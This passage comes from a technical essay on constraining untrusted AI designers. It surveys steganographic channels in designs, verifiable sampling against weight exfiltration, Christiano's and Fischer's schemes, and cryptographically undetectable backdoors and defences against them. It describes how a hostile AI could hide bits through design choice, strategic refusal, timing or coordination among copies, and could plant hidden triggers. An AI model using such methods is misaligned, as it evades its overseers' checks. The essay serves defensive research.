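The number of valid designs limits how much information the designer can convey by choosing among them. If 2^k designs are equally acceptable, the designer and an accomplice can number them in advance, and delivering a particular one conveys k bits. The lock in the first section, with its 1,000 swappable AND gates, allowed 1,000 bits. If only one design is acceptable, k is 0 and the designer can decide only whether to deliver it.

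### How much a choice can carry

Steganography means hiding a message in communication that looks ordinary. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, model ordinary communication as a probability distribution over the documents a sender might send next. The sender and the receiver share a secret key. Their scheme is secure if an observer who knows the distribution but not the key can't efficiently distinguish documents with a hidden message from ordinary ones. The room for hiding depends on how unpredictable the ordinary documents are, which they measure by

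min-entropy = −log2(probability of the most likely document).

With 2^k equally likely designs, this is k bits. If an honest designer would deliver the same design nine times out of ten, it is only 0.15 bits, and a designer that often delivered other designs would soon stand out. But users rarely know what an honest AI system would have delivered, so a hostile one can probably use any valid design without arousing suspicion.

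A sender who knows nothing about how the documents work can still use the trick that hid a byte in a digital signature, by generating honest documents until one happens to encode the right bits. Hiding w bits this way takes about 2^w attempts. Dedić and colleagues proved that any secure and reliable scheme limited to such sampling needs at least roughly a fifth of that number, so hiding forty bits takes hundreds of billions of attempts. This limit doesn't apply to a designer that understands circuits, because it can put the wires directly in the order it wants.

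### Choices that anybody can recompute

The simplest remedy is a public rule that determines the choice. Cryptographic standards need many arbitrary-looking constants, and designers often derive them by a method anyone can repeat. The hash function SHA-256, for example, uses as constants the first 32 bits after the binary point of the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers.

Such a rule could have removed the suspicion about the constant Q in Dual_EC_DRBG. The designers could have hashed a published phrase and used the result as the first coordinate of Q, adding 1 until they found a point on the curve. To know the trapdoor number e, they would have had to choose e first, compute Q from it, and then find a phrase that leads to that Q, which would have required inverting the hash function.

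Somebody still has to choose the rule. With 8 respectable hash functions, 32 famous numbers to start from, 16 ways to cut out the digits and 16 ways to continue after a failed attempt, a designer has 65,536 innocent-looking rules, or 16 bits of choice. If one constant in 10,000 had a weakness that only the designer knew about, we would expect six or seven of these rules to produce one. In 2014 a group of cryptographers that included Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange demonstrated the problem by deriving an elliptic curve from the cosine of 1. One of its constants, written in hexadecimal, contains the string BADA55. The user should therefore fix the rule before the designer starts work.

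Random numbers can be treated the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server that runs a language model and smuggles out the model's weights in its answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server then picks one at random. In one common method, the server uses a seed to generate a random number for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Given the model, the prompt and the seed, only one token is correct, so a trusted machine can repeat the calculation and check that the server's token matches.

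Rounding differs slightly between machines, so they may pick different tokens when two are nearly tied, and the check has to tolerate this. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity to leak data, with false alarms below 1 percent. By one estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The server must not choose the seed, because it could try seeds until the answer contained the bits to be leaked.

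Rinberg and colleagues note that the method doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behavior. This is a serious gap if the model itself is the untrusted designer, because if it has learned to hide messages in its designs, rerunning it with the same seed reproduces both the design and the message.

This freedom is harder to remove from zero-knowledge proofs, which don't work without random choices by the prover. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues) has the prover and the verifier each publish one message in advance that commits them to their randomness. After that, the prover can produce essentially only one acceptable proof, so an outside observer would notice any attempt to send a message by deviating from it. At least one of the two parties must be honest during the preparation. The paper shows that if both are dishonest,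 hidden messages can't be prevented for any but easy problems. A dishonest party can also hide something in its first message.

In *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025) achieve something similar for single-message proofs. After publishing a key once, the prover can produce a second valid proof of the same statement only if it knows a second secret that makes the statement true. When a chip company proves something about a sealed design, many designs might fit the same statement. Each design would then have a unique proof, but the company could still choose among the designs.

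### Getting a design out one bit at a time

Public rules work for constants and random numbers because the user can repeat the calculation. But users ask an AI system for designs they couldn't calculate themselves. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano proposed a way to get such a design without letting the AI choose it.

The AI hands its design to a filter, a program that checks whether the design is valid and meets any extra conditions in the question. The filter outputs only "yes" or "no", and always after exactly ten minutes. The user then asks for ever more specific designs, each time from a fresh AI. Suppose the valid designs are the bit strings 0110, 1010 and 1101. The questions would go like this:

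| Is there a valid design that | Filter's output | What the user concludes |
|---|---|---|
| has 1, 2 or 3 bits? (three questions) | no | It has at least 4 bits |
| has 4 bits? | yes | The shortest has 4 bits |
| has 4 bits and begins with 0? | yes | The first bit is 0 |
| has 4 bits and begins with 00? | no | It begins with 01 |
| has 4 bits and begins with 010? | no | It begins with 011 |
| is 0110? | yes | The design is 0110 |

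The user gets the shortest valid design, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short, so no AI has picked it. Whether the shortest design is safe is a separate question, discussed in the section on compression.

An AI can't fake a "yes", because the filter checks the design, but it can cause a false "no" by withholding a valid design. If the AI asked about designs that begin with 0 withholds 0110, the search continues among those that begin with 1 and ends at 1010. A second false "no" would lead the search to 1101 instead. The method therefore depends on each AI trying to succeed. In the essay, the AI is a genie that hates humanity but cares even more about its own fate, and the user frees it after a "yes" and destroys it after a "no". A real AI would need a goal such as having a reward button pressed before a punishment button. Christiano thought it would be much easier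 to give an AI such a goal than to give it good values.

This procedure takes up to two questions per bit, or two million for a million-bit design. Christiano also sketched a shortcut that needs about 80 questions for an answer a trillion bits long. It uses about 40 questions to find the right length. It then adds random conditions, each satisfied by half of all strings, and uses another 40 or so questions to find how many conditions leave just one valid answer. The filter can then let out the whole answer, which is a random valid answer instead of the first one.

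### Proving that no earlier design exists

In 2022 Simon Fischer proposed using interactive proofs to close the gap left by false refusals. The AI delivers a design and has to prove to a trusted verifier that no valid design comes before it in the agreed order. In the small example, it would have to prove that no string of three bits or fewer is valid, and that none of the six strings from 0000 to 0101 is. If an AI withheld 0110 and offered 1010, its proof would fail, because 0110 comes earlier. The AI can therefore deliver only the first valid design or nothing. Fischer used "NP oracle" for a system that can only supply checkable solutions, and "IP oracle" for one that can also prove claims such as "no solution exists".

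Complexity theorists have studied the same requirement for other reasons. Many fast algorithms make random choices and can return a different correct answer on each run. A pseudodeterministic algorithm also makes random choices but nearly always returns the same answer, called the canonical answer. Researchers have found such algorithms for several problems, including finding a number that isn't a square modulo a given prime. Modulo 11, for example, those numbers are 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Modulo a 2,048-bit prime, about half of all numbers qualify, so an untrusted program free to choose among them could hide more than 2,000 bits in its answer.

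Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, extended the idea to a hostile prover. For each input x that has a solution there must be one canonical solution s(x) such that

- some prover gets the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3, and
- whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs either s(x) or nothing with probability at least 2/3.

Repetition brings both probabilities as close to 1 as the user likes. For any problem whose solutions are easy to check, a powerful prover can use the sumcheck protocol to show that a solution comes first alphabetically. The number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. A fixed number of rounds is very unlikely to be enough for the hardest of these problems, because that would provably contradict a widely held belief in complexity theory.

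It is enough for matching two copies of a network that label its parts differently, a task like comparing a chip's wiring diagram with a list of its gates. If the chip contains 20 identical blocks, there are 20! ways to match them, which leaves the designer about 61 bits of choice. In the protocol, the prover establishes the first matching by showing that certain pairs of modified networks are different. To test such a claim, the verifier secretly picks one network of the pair, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the two networks differed only in their labels, the prover would have to guess.

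*Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols for problems that a computer can already solve in reasonable time. The prover also runs in reasonable time, and the verifier needs far less time than the best known method of finding a solution. These protocols would suit a user who could do the calculation but wants to save computing time.

This is harder to do for complex designs. One reader suggested to Christiano that the AI should prove its answer was the shortest. Christiano replied that a very capable AI might find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but very probably couldn't show that no shorter one exists. His own scheme asked only for the shortest proof the AI could find, and he admitted that this made it hard to define "no influence". Circuits are harder still. To show that no earlier lock circuit is valid, the AI would have to prove that every earlier circuit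 goes wrong on some card. An interactive proof can express this claim, but no known prover could finish the proof for a circuit with thousands of gates.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, avoids the proof that no earlier design exists. The user picks a random hash function h that assigns every possible design one of p values, and accepts a design only if it is valid and h gives it the value 0. Both conditions are easy to check. Let S be the set of valid designs and D the set of dangerous designs among them. Each design gets the value 0 with probability 1/p, so about |S|/p valid designs remain acceptable, and

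probability that any dangerous design remains ≤ |D|/p.

This follows from adding up the probabilities for the individual dangerous designs. If the hash values of any two designs are also independent, the chance that no valid design remains is at most p/|S|. For 2^60 valid designs, of which 2^20 are dangerous, this gives:

| p | Valid designs left, on average | Chance that a dangerous one is left | Chance that nothing valid is left | Hidden choice left |
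|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | 2^30 | at most 2^-10 | at most 2^-30 | about 30 bits |
| 2^40 | 2^20 | at most 2^-20 | at most 2^-20 | about 20 bits |
| 2^50 | 2^10 | at most 2^-30 | at most 2^-10 | about 10 bits |

With p = 2^40, both risks are below one in a million. But the designer can still choose among about a million designs. That choice can carry about 20 bits, enough to send an accomplice one of a million prearranged orders. Raising p to about 2^60 would leave roughly one valid design, chosen almost at random, but there might well be none.

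The hash function can be simple. For p = 2^40, the user flips coins to pick 40 random subsets of the design's bits, then flips one more coin per subset to decide whether it must contain an odd or even number of 1s. These parity conditions are another form of the random conditions in Christiano's shortcut.

Fischer assumes that dangerous designs are rare. He argues that a design is dangerous only because somebody optimised it heavily for a harmful goal, and that few designs can score so highly on any goal. One reader worried about a backdoor that needs a particular piece of code, a compiler bug and a hardware timing flaw all at once. Fischer answered that such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations.

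Dangerous designs may well be a tiny fraction of the valid designs, but the bound depends on how many there are. The lock that also opens for k has 1,000 AND gates whose inputs can be swapped, so it exists in at least 2^1000 equally dangerous versions. With p = 2^40, about 2^960 of them would pass. The designer could find one quickly by solving a small system of equations, with 40 odd-or-even conditions on 1,000 free swaps. The user should therefore require a standard form first, for example with the lower-numbered wire always listed first, so that trivial variants count as one design. However, a capable designer will probably know of variants that the standard form misses.

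Choosing p is also difficult because nobody can count S or D for a real task. Fischer suggests estimating S from similar, easier problems with known solutions. He expects a wide margin, because taking over the world is much harder than most tasks. If no answer comes, the user will be tempted to lower p, so a hostile designer can wait. In the example, it would wait until p had dropped to about 2^20, when one dangerous design can be expected to pass.

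The user can limit the total risk by fixing a schedule in advance. If the user starts at p = 2^60, halves p and picks a new hash function after every refusal, and stops for good at 2^40, the total chance that a dangerous design passes is below 2^-19, or about 1 in 500,000. But if the user stays at 2^40 and keeps trying new hash functions, each one gives the designer another chance, and after a million attempts the bound is useless.

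### Refusals, timing and coordination

All of these schemes leave the designer free to refuse, so its choice to answer or refuse each question can carry one bit. A reader of Fischer's post thought an AI might be able to conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way, which would take about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed, and added that it could be worse if the AI tricked people into asking more questions or different ones. He had already called strategic refusal a potentially fatal problem for his 2022 proposal. He suggests committing to a list of questions in advance, retraining or no longer using a system that seems to be holding back, and comparing several systems on the same problems. Comparison fails if all sufficiently capable systems hold back on the same questions.

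Timing is easier to deal with. An AI that could answer in any of 1,024 distinguishable seconds could convey 10 extra bits through its choice of when to answer. Christiano proposed having the filter always report after a fixed time, which removes those bits.

The most debated problem in 2010 was coordination between AIs. Christiano's scheme uses a new AI for each question, and critics pointed out that these AIs could work together without communicating. By assuming that the others think as it does, each could arrive at the same obvious plan, such as "give only the first valid answer that contains a message harmful to humanity". The AIs asked about earlier answers would then give no answer and accept their punishment, and a later AI would deliver the harmful message.

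Christiano replied that no AI would make this sacrifice, because each cares most about its own reward, would lose that reward for good by refusing, and could not be compensated by anything the others did afterwards. His critics answered that an AI that took over the world might find a way to undo the punishment. They also argued that an AI might commit to cooperating before it knew whether it would have to make the sacrifice, much as people buy insurance before they know who will have an accident.

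He came to agree that his argument had a gap, because nobody knew how to prove what a rational agent would do in such a situation. In a later edit, he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and credited remarks by Wei Dai and another commenter. He subsequently added that he had defined the problem too loosely. This objection applies less to the interactive version, because AIs that coordinate can still refuse together, but they can't prove a false "no" and so can't steer the search to a design of their choice.

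Armstrong and O'Rourke reached a similar conclusion in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) about systems that may only pick from a short list of safe answers. Suppose the user considers any 5-bit message safe but needs a 10-bit answer, and asks two systems for half each. The two halves may be harmless separately but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this approach acceptable only if the user can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. In Christiano's search, only the "yes" answers meet this condition.

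### When ordinary designs are unsafe

Removing the designer's choice gives the user a typical valid design, or at least one that nobody picked with bad intent. Christiano conceded that this doesn't help if nearly all valid designs are harmful, and suggested that most cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. This can easily happen with the lock too. Suppose the specification is only "the door opens for every code on the list", and the user picks a function at random from all those that meet it. Half of these functions open the door for any given card not on the list, so the random lock opens for about half of all cards.

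Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made this objection to Fischer's method. In his example, an AI produces a plan to cure cancer that uses cloud computers and several databases. Nothing in the plan is malicious, but it never mentions setting passwords on the databases. Within hours, strangers copy the AI's own weights, and others are soon running it without safeguards. Security takes deliberate work, so most plans that don't mention it are insecure, even if the AI adds nothing harmful to them.

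He also argued that a single bit of hostile choice could be enough if it decided between a database program that is secure by default and one that isn't. Other readers replied that Fischer's method doesn't let the AI choose which bit it controls. If two valid plans survive the random restriction, the AI can pick either, but it doesn't control which two survive. If half of all valid plans are insecure, a random plan has a 50 percent chance of being insecure, and letting the AI choose between two raises this to 75 percent. With a million survivors, as in the example with p = 2^40, the AI would almost certainly find an insecure plan even if only one valid plan in 10,000 were insecure.

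Fischer answered that his method removes the superhuman opponent and leaves only ordinary security problems. He said people can handle those by keeping the AI's computer offline and running the plan on a different one. Gwern doubted that people would take these precautions, since they had already connected language models to the internet. Fischer seems right that defending against carelessness is easier than defending against a hostile designer. But his bound covers insecure plans only if they are rare, and Gwern gives good reasons to think they aren't. To rule out ordinary insecurity, the user has to add the missing requirements to the specification.

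### Whether a safe prover is useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, has considered an even stricter system, called a provability oracle. People choose a mathematical statement, the AI looks for a proof from the standard axioms of set theory, and a checker outputs a single bit indicating whether the AI found a valid one. The proof never leaves the machine, which is destroyed with thermite afterwards. Yudkowsky grants that this might be safe, but thinks it would be nearly useless for preventing an AI catastrophe. His research institute rarely knew which theorem it needed, and he estimates that such an oracle would have advanced its work by a week or a month.

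Fischer's 2022 proposal partly addresses this, because a series of yes-or-no questions can extract a complete design. He thought the method would clearly work for software and hardware with a precise specification, and for finding security flaws in existing programs, but he doubted that these uses alone could protect the world from other AI systems. He thought designing molecular machines might be enough, if somebody could state mathematically what such a machine must do.

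Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for someone who only wants a safe lock, because that user can write down the theorem. It applies to users who don't yet know what to ask for. They could let the AI suggest which theorem to prove or which specification to use, but the AI would then be choosing among many acceptable answers again, and no check on the finished design would limit that choice.

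## Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Inspecting a finished design can expose a backdoor only if the backdoor leaves some trace. The lock in the second section had one even when its designer hid the extra code k behind a one-way function, because a reader of the circuit could see the function and ask what it was for. Cryptographers have proved that a designer can remove even this trace from some learned models, so that no efficient program can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without, as long as certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

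### Two theorems about learned models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to people who would otherwise be refused a loan.

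The company replaces the honest training procedure with one that produces both a model and a key. The company can use the key to turn any input x into a nearby x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time program can do noticeably better than chance at telling which of the two procedures produced a given model. The paper proves one theorem for an inspector who can only query the model and one for an inspector who also sees its weights.

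| | Queries only | Weights visible |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (for cosine networks), or sparse PCA is hard (for ReLU networks) |
| What the inspector can't do | Find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

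A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of finding short distances between points in a lattice. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the many measurements.

The first theorem uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a model changes its answer only for signed inputs, finding a trigger requires forging a signature. Seeing the weights wouldn't make forgery easier, though it might reveal that the model checks signatures.

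In the second theorem, the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but cheats on the random numbers. These numbers contain a secret pattern, yet they pass every efficient test of randomness. The constant Q in Dual_EC_DRBG posed a similar danger, because somebody had to choose it too.

The model could therefore have the backdoor even if the company gave the bank a sound interactive proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this protects a customer who only rents computing power. A customer who pays for expertise would still be exposed, because the company also chooses the algorithm.

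Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but is no longer changed by gradient descent, the usual training method. The rebuilt network has one more layer and is roughly the same size. The paper leaves open whether the backdoors in the second theorem would survive further training.

### How far the theorems reach

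A network with one hidden layer is far simpler than the models people use today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances by much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

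Their backdoor makes the model treat very different inputs as nearly the same. The trainer knows a secret pattern z, and adding z to any input hardly changes the output. The weights of the backdoored and honest models have such similar distributions that even an inspector with unlimited computing time can tell the models apart only slightly better than by guessing. For an input of n numbers compressed to m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million numbers compressed to 100, that is at most about 1 percent.

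An inspector with unlimited time could find a pair of inputs that the model confuses, but that wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor, because honest models have such pairs too. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing how to produce such a pair, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard assumptions.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 result for cosine networks. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the trainer's, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives the trainer no power that an outsider lacks.

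These results are mostly theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports an implementation of the 2022 scheme for cosine networks. We can learn little from either about a large language model trained in the usual way.

In all these cases, the designer controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data is in a weaker position. If a training procedure can learn the rule for a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

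Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem. This is reassuring for a user who trains a model on bought data, but the reconstruction needs examples that set off the backdoor, which a user who doesn't know a rare trigger won't have. The result also doesn't help against an untrusted designer who trains the model.

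### Why obfuscation blocks a general detector

An obfuscator is a program that makes another program very hard to understand without changing its behavior. Cryptographers use a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient program can determine which one an obfuscated circuit came from. Research on this kind of obfuscation began in 2001, and in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

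With such an obfuscator, a designer can defeat any efficient detector. Let f be the honest lock, and let g be the lock that also opens for the code k. A one-way function hides k, so nobody can work it out even from g's unobfuscated circuit. Suppose an efficient detector could distinguish an obfuscated f from an obfuscated g. For any code t, we can build a mixed lock that behaves like g for codes below t and like f for all others. This lock does exactly what g does if k is below t, and exactly what f does otherwise, so we can find out whether k is below t by running the detector on an obfuscated mixed lock. Halving the range of possible codes 128 times in this way would give us k, which we assumed nobody could work out, so no such detector exists.

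However, a user can refuse an obfuscated circuit because it looks obfuscated. This defence is practical as long as honest designs are readable. A 2024 method uses obfuscation to hide backdoors in neural networks and language models, but even its honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical. But large neural networks are hard to read even when nobody has obfuscated them, so a user who refused everything unreadable would have to refuse most learned models.

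Filters that read only a language model's inputs and outputs have similar limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally infeasible for a filter separate from the model to block harmful prompts or answers.

### The backdoor-defence game

An inspector who gets only the model has to find the trigger among all possible inputs. A monitor that watches the model in use has an easier job, because it sees the trigger when somebody presents it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this situation as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The players agree on a class of functions, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and on a small number ε.

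1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an honest function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

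The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more random inputs from the distribution, but never gets the other function for comparison.

The trigger x* has to be drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f. Suppose the class consists of locks that each open for exactly one code, and all codes are equally likely. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, he would make f open for x* and f* open for some other random code. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a lock and a random code that doesn't open it (except with negligible probability), and could only guess.

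If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. With d for this dimension, the best possible chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

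The defender learns a replacement for the function he was given. He evaluates the function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses the answers to predict its answer on the suspicious input. With probability at least 4/5, f and f* agree on all of the random inputs, so the prediction reflects f even if the defender was given f*. He repeats this with fresh random inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the failure rate is provably at most about 1.5 percent.

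This is fairly intuitive for a lock with 150 enrolled codes. Suppose half the cards presented to it carry enrolled codes and the rest carry random ones. After 10,000 cards, the defender has seen each enrolled code about 33 times, so it is suspicious if a new code then opens the door.

The general method takes exponential time. But if an efficient program can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that program to defend the class efficiently. Efficient defence does not seem to require efficient learning, however. In a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function, Christiano and colleagues found a class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently. Any two functions in it differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function that is close enough to f. They conjecture that such a class also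 exists in the ordinary model if one-way functions exist.

If one-way functions and obfuscators exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits of polynomial size. Even when shown the trigger, the defender can do no better than guess. In the proof, the honest function's answers look random, so no single answer seems wrong. The theorem applies to functions whose correct answers the user has no independent way to check. A door lock is different, because a user who sees k open the door can look for k on the list.

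Some defences use how a function reaches its answer and don't need to learn anything. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them can only be triggered after many tests. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the chance that a random input goes through more than 30 tests is less than one in two million, so the defender can flag any input that does.

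A similar check fails for general formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. Every gate in it receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a search for gates with rare inputs would find nothing. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active. UCI, which compares signals several gates apart, would also flag the formula.

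Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates when it recognises signs of training and stops when they are missing. They point out that the conditions that make their defence strong may not hold for such a system. Its trigger isn't guaranteed to be random, and a defence based on learning depends on the kind of process that produced the system. But a real user, unlike the defender in the game, may know how the model was trained. In their proof for circuits, for example, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function would easily recognise the trigger.

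### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise a backdoor whether or not one exists. It compares them to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir.

The 2022 paper had already proposed running the model on several noisy copies of each input and averaging its answers. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes or corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

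The newer methods go back to research from the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program should compute a linear function modulo a prime, meaning that f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u) for every u. A hostile designer has made it wrong on 1 percent of inputs, including the x the user cares about. The user picks u at random, runs the program on u and x − u, and adds the results. The designer can't predict u, and each of the two inputs, taken alone, is random, so each has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted and the sum is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. If the user repeats this 11 times with a new random u each time and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong less than once in 30 million.

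Real-valued inputs are harder to handle because x − u may lie outside the range the model was trained on. The user instead picks two random points on a line through x, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from its answers to estimate the value at x. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number n of input variables, and the user needs no new data, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. To guarantee an answer within δ of the correct one, the supplied model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 variables, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the result. The designer can still influence the answer within the margin δ.

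Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method that produces a whole clean model for tasks close to functions they call Fourier-heavy, which include shallow decision trees. In every case, the user gets essentially the same result whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor, so the designer can no longer choose which accurate model the user ends up with.

The user doesn't have to trust the model, since they can check its average accuracy on random samples. But the task must have a simple structure that the user knows. The door lock has no such structure, because the answers for other cards don't help the user work out whether a particular code is on the list. Nobody knows of such a structure for most tasks people use language models for, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

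### Getting the untrusted AI to help

Christiano and colleagues' defender works alone. In *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* (2025), Westover instead lets a weak user question the AI that built the model. The user has a trusted source of answers, g, such as a panel of people, but consulting it takes a lot of time or money. The user wants a replacement that takes less, and the AI supplies one, f. A wrong answer would be catastrophic on one randomly placed input, x*. The user can consult g only during testing, and must flag x* if f gets it wrong, without flagging many other inputs if the AI was honest.

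The user first runs g on many random inputs. Let S be the set of all functions in the agreed class that match g's output on every tested input. If the class has 2^1000 functions and the user tests 100,000 inputs, it is practically certain that every function in S agrees with g on at least 99 percent of inputs. The user can't list S, but the AI can use an interactive proof to show how large S is.

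When an input x arrives later, the AI has to prove that a large share of the functions in S give the same answer as f. If f is wrong on x*, most of S will almost certainly give the same answer as g, so the AI can't complete the proof and the user flags the input. The proof uses a protocol by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser, in which the user picks a random hash function and a random value, then asks the AI for a matching function from S that hashes to that value. Such a function probably exists if many functions in S match f on x, but probably doesn't if few do.

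The theorem covers circuits of polynomial size, the class that an efficient defender can't protect alone. But its assumptions are unrealistic, as Westover acknowledges. The AI needs unlimited computing power, because it has to count functions in a set that may have 2^1000 candidates. It must also supply a proof for every input after the model is in use, though the user can send the random numbers in advance so one message is enough. The theorem also assumes a single catastrophic input whose position the AI doesn't choose, whereas a hostile designer would choose the position and probably plant more than one such input.

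### Refusing a model that comes without a proof

The impossibility results apply to users who must judge any design they are given. Like Rice's theorem, they don't affect a user who accepts only designs that come with a proof, because obfuscation can hide the extra code k but can't make a false claim provable. An honest designer who can't prove an obfuscated lock correct can deliver the plain circuit instead.

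This is harder for the bank, which can't state mathematically which applicants deserve a loan. It could ask for proof of a narrower property, such as that small changes to an application never change the decision. But the 2022 theorem implies that no efficient program can find such proofs for honest cosine networks. The program would fail on backdoored networks, which lack the property, so it would distinguish them from honest ones, which the theorem rules out. A bank that required the proof would therefore have to reject honest networks too.

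The bank can avoid this by asking for a model that makes the proof easy. If the system rounds every requested amount to the nearest thousand before passing it to the network, a short proof shows that changing the amount can't affect the decision unless the rounded amount also changes. That stops the company from hiding its signal in the last three digits, but the bank would need a similar restriction for every other detail that an applicant could change.

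## Plans and physical designs that cannot be fully specified

Most people who ask an AI system for a plan can't state mathematically what would make it a good one, just as the bank in the previous section couldn't state which applicants deserve a loan. A circuit is unusually easy to reason about because a list of its gates describes nearly everything it does, but nobody has a comparable description of a factory, a patient or a city. A proof about any of these is a proof about a model of it, and someone has to check separately whether the model is accurate.

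Harm is also hard to define for some plans and designs, though it is easy for the door lock. For a medicine, a chemist can specify which protein the molecule should bind to, but "does not harm the patient" covers side effects that nobody has thought of, and doctors knowingly accept some harm from a drug that cures cancer. With a policy plan, such as a new tax, people may agree about every consequence and still disagree about which ones are harmful.

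### One plan and the evidence for its parts

Suppose an AI system plans the automation of a bottling plant. Self-driving carts will carry crates between machines and share the floor with 40 workers. The owner wants to know, among other things, that no cart will hit anybody.

Some of this is easy to prove. If one cart is scheduled to use a crossing from second 0 to second 60 and the next from second 65 to second 120, the intervals don't overlap. A short program can check every such pair in the timetable. But this only proves that the scheduled times don't overlap, and a real cart may be more than five seconds late.

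Braking is harder. A cart brakes when its sensor detects a person 2 metres ahead, and the distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. At 2 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it stops within 2 metres if a is at least 1.43 m/s². On a dry floor a might be 2, and the cart stops after 1.6 metres. On a wet floor a might be 1, and the cart needs 2.6 metres. The proof is correct in both cases, because it assumes a braking rate of at least 1.43.

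The owner can measure how often braking fails. After 3,000 successful test stops, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, by the 3/N rule from the first section. At 500 stops a day, that would still allow a failure every two days. The bound also applies only to floors like the ones in the test. A hostile designer could send the carts through the washing area ten minutes after the hoses have run, using the wet floor as the trigger and a collision as the payload. The timetable would have no overlaps, the control program would be correct, and the plan would not mention water.

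| Claim about the plan | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
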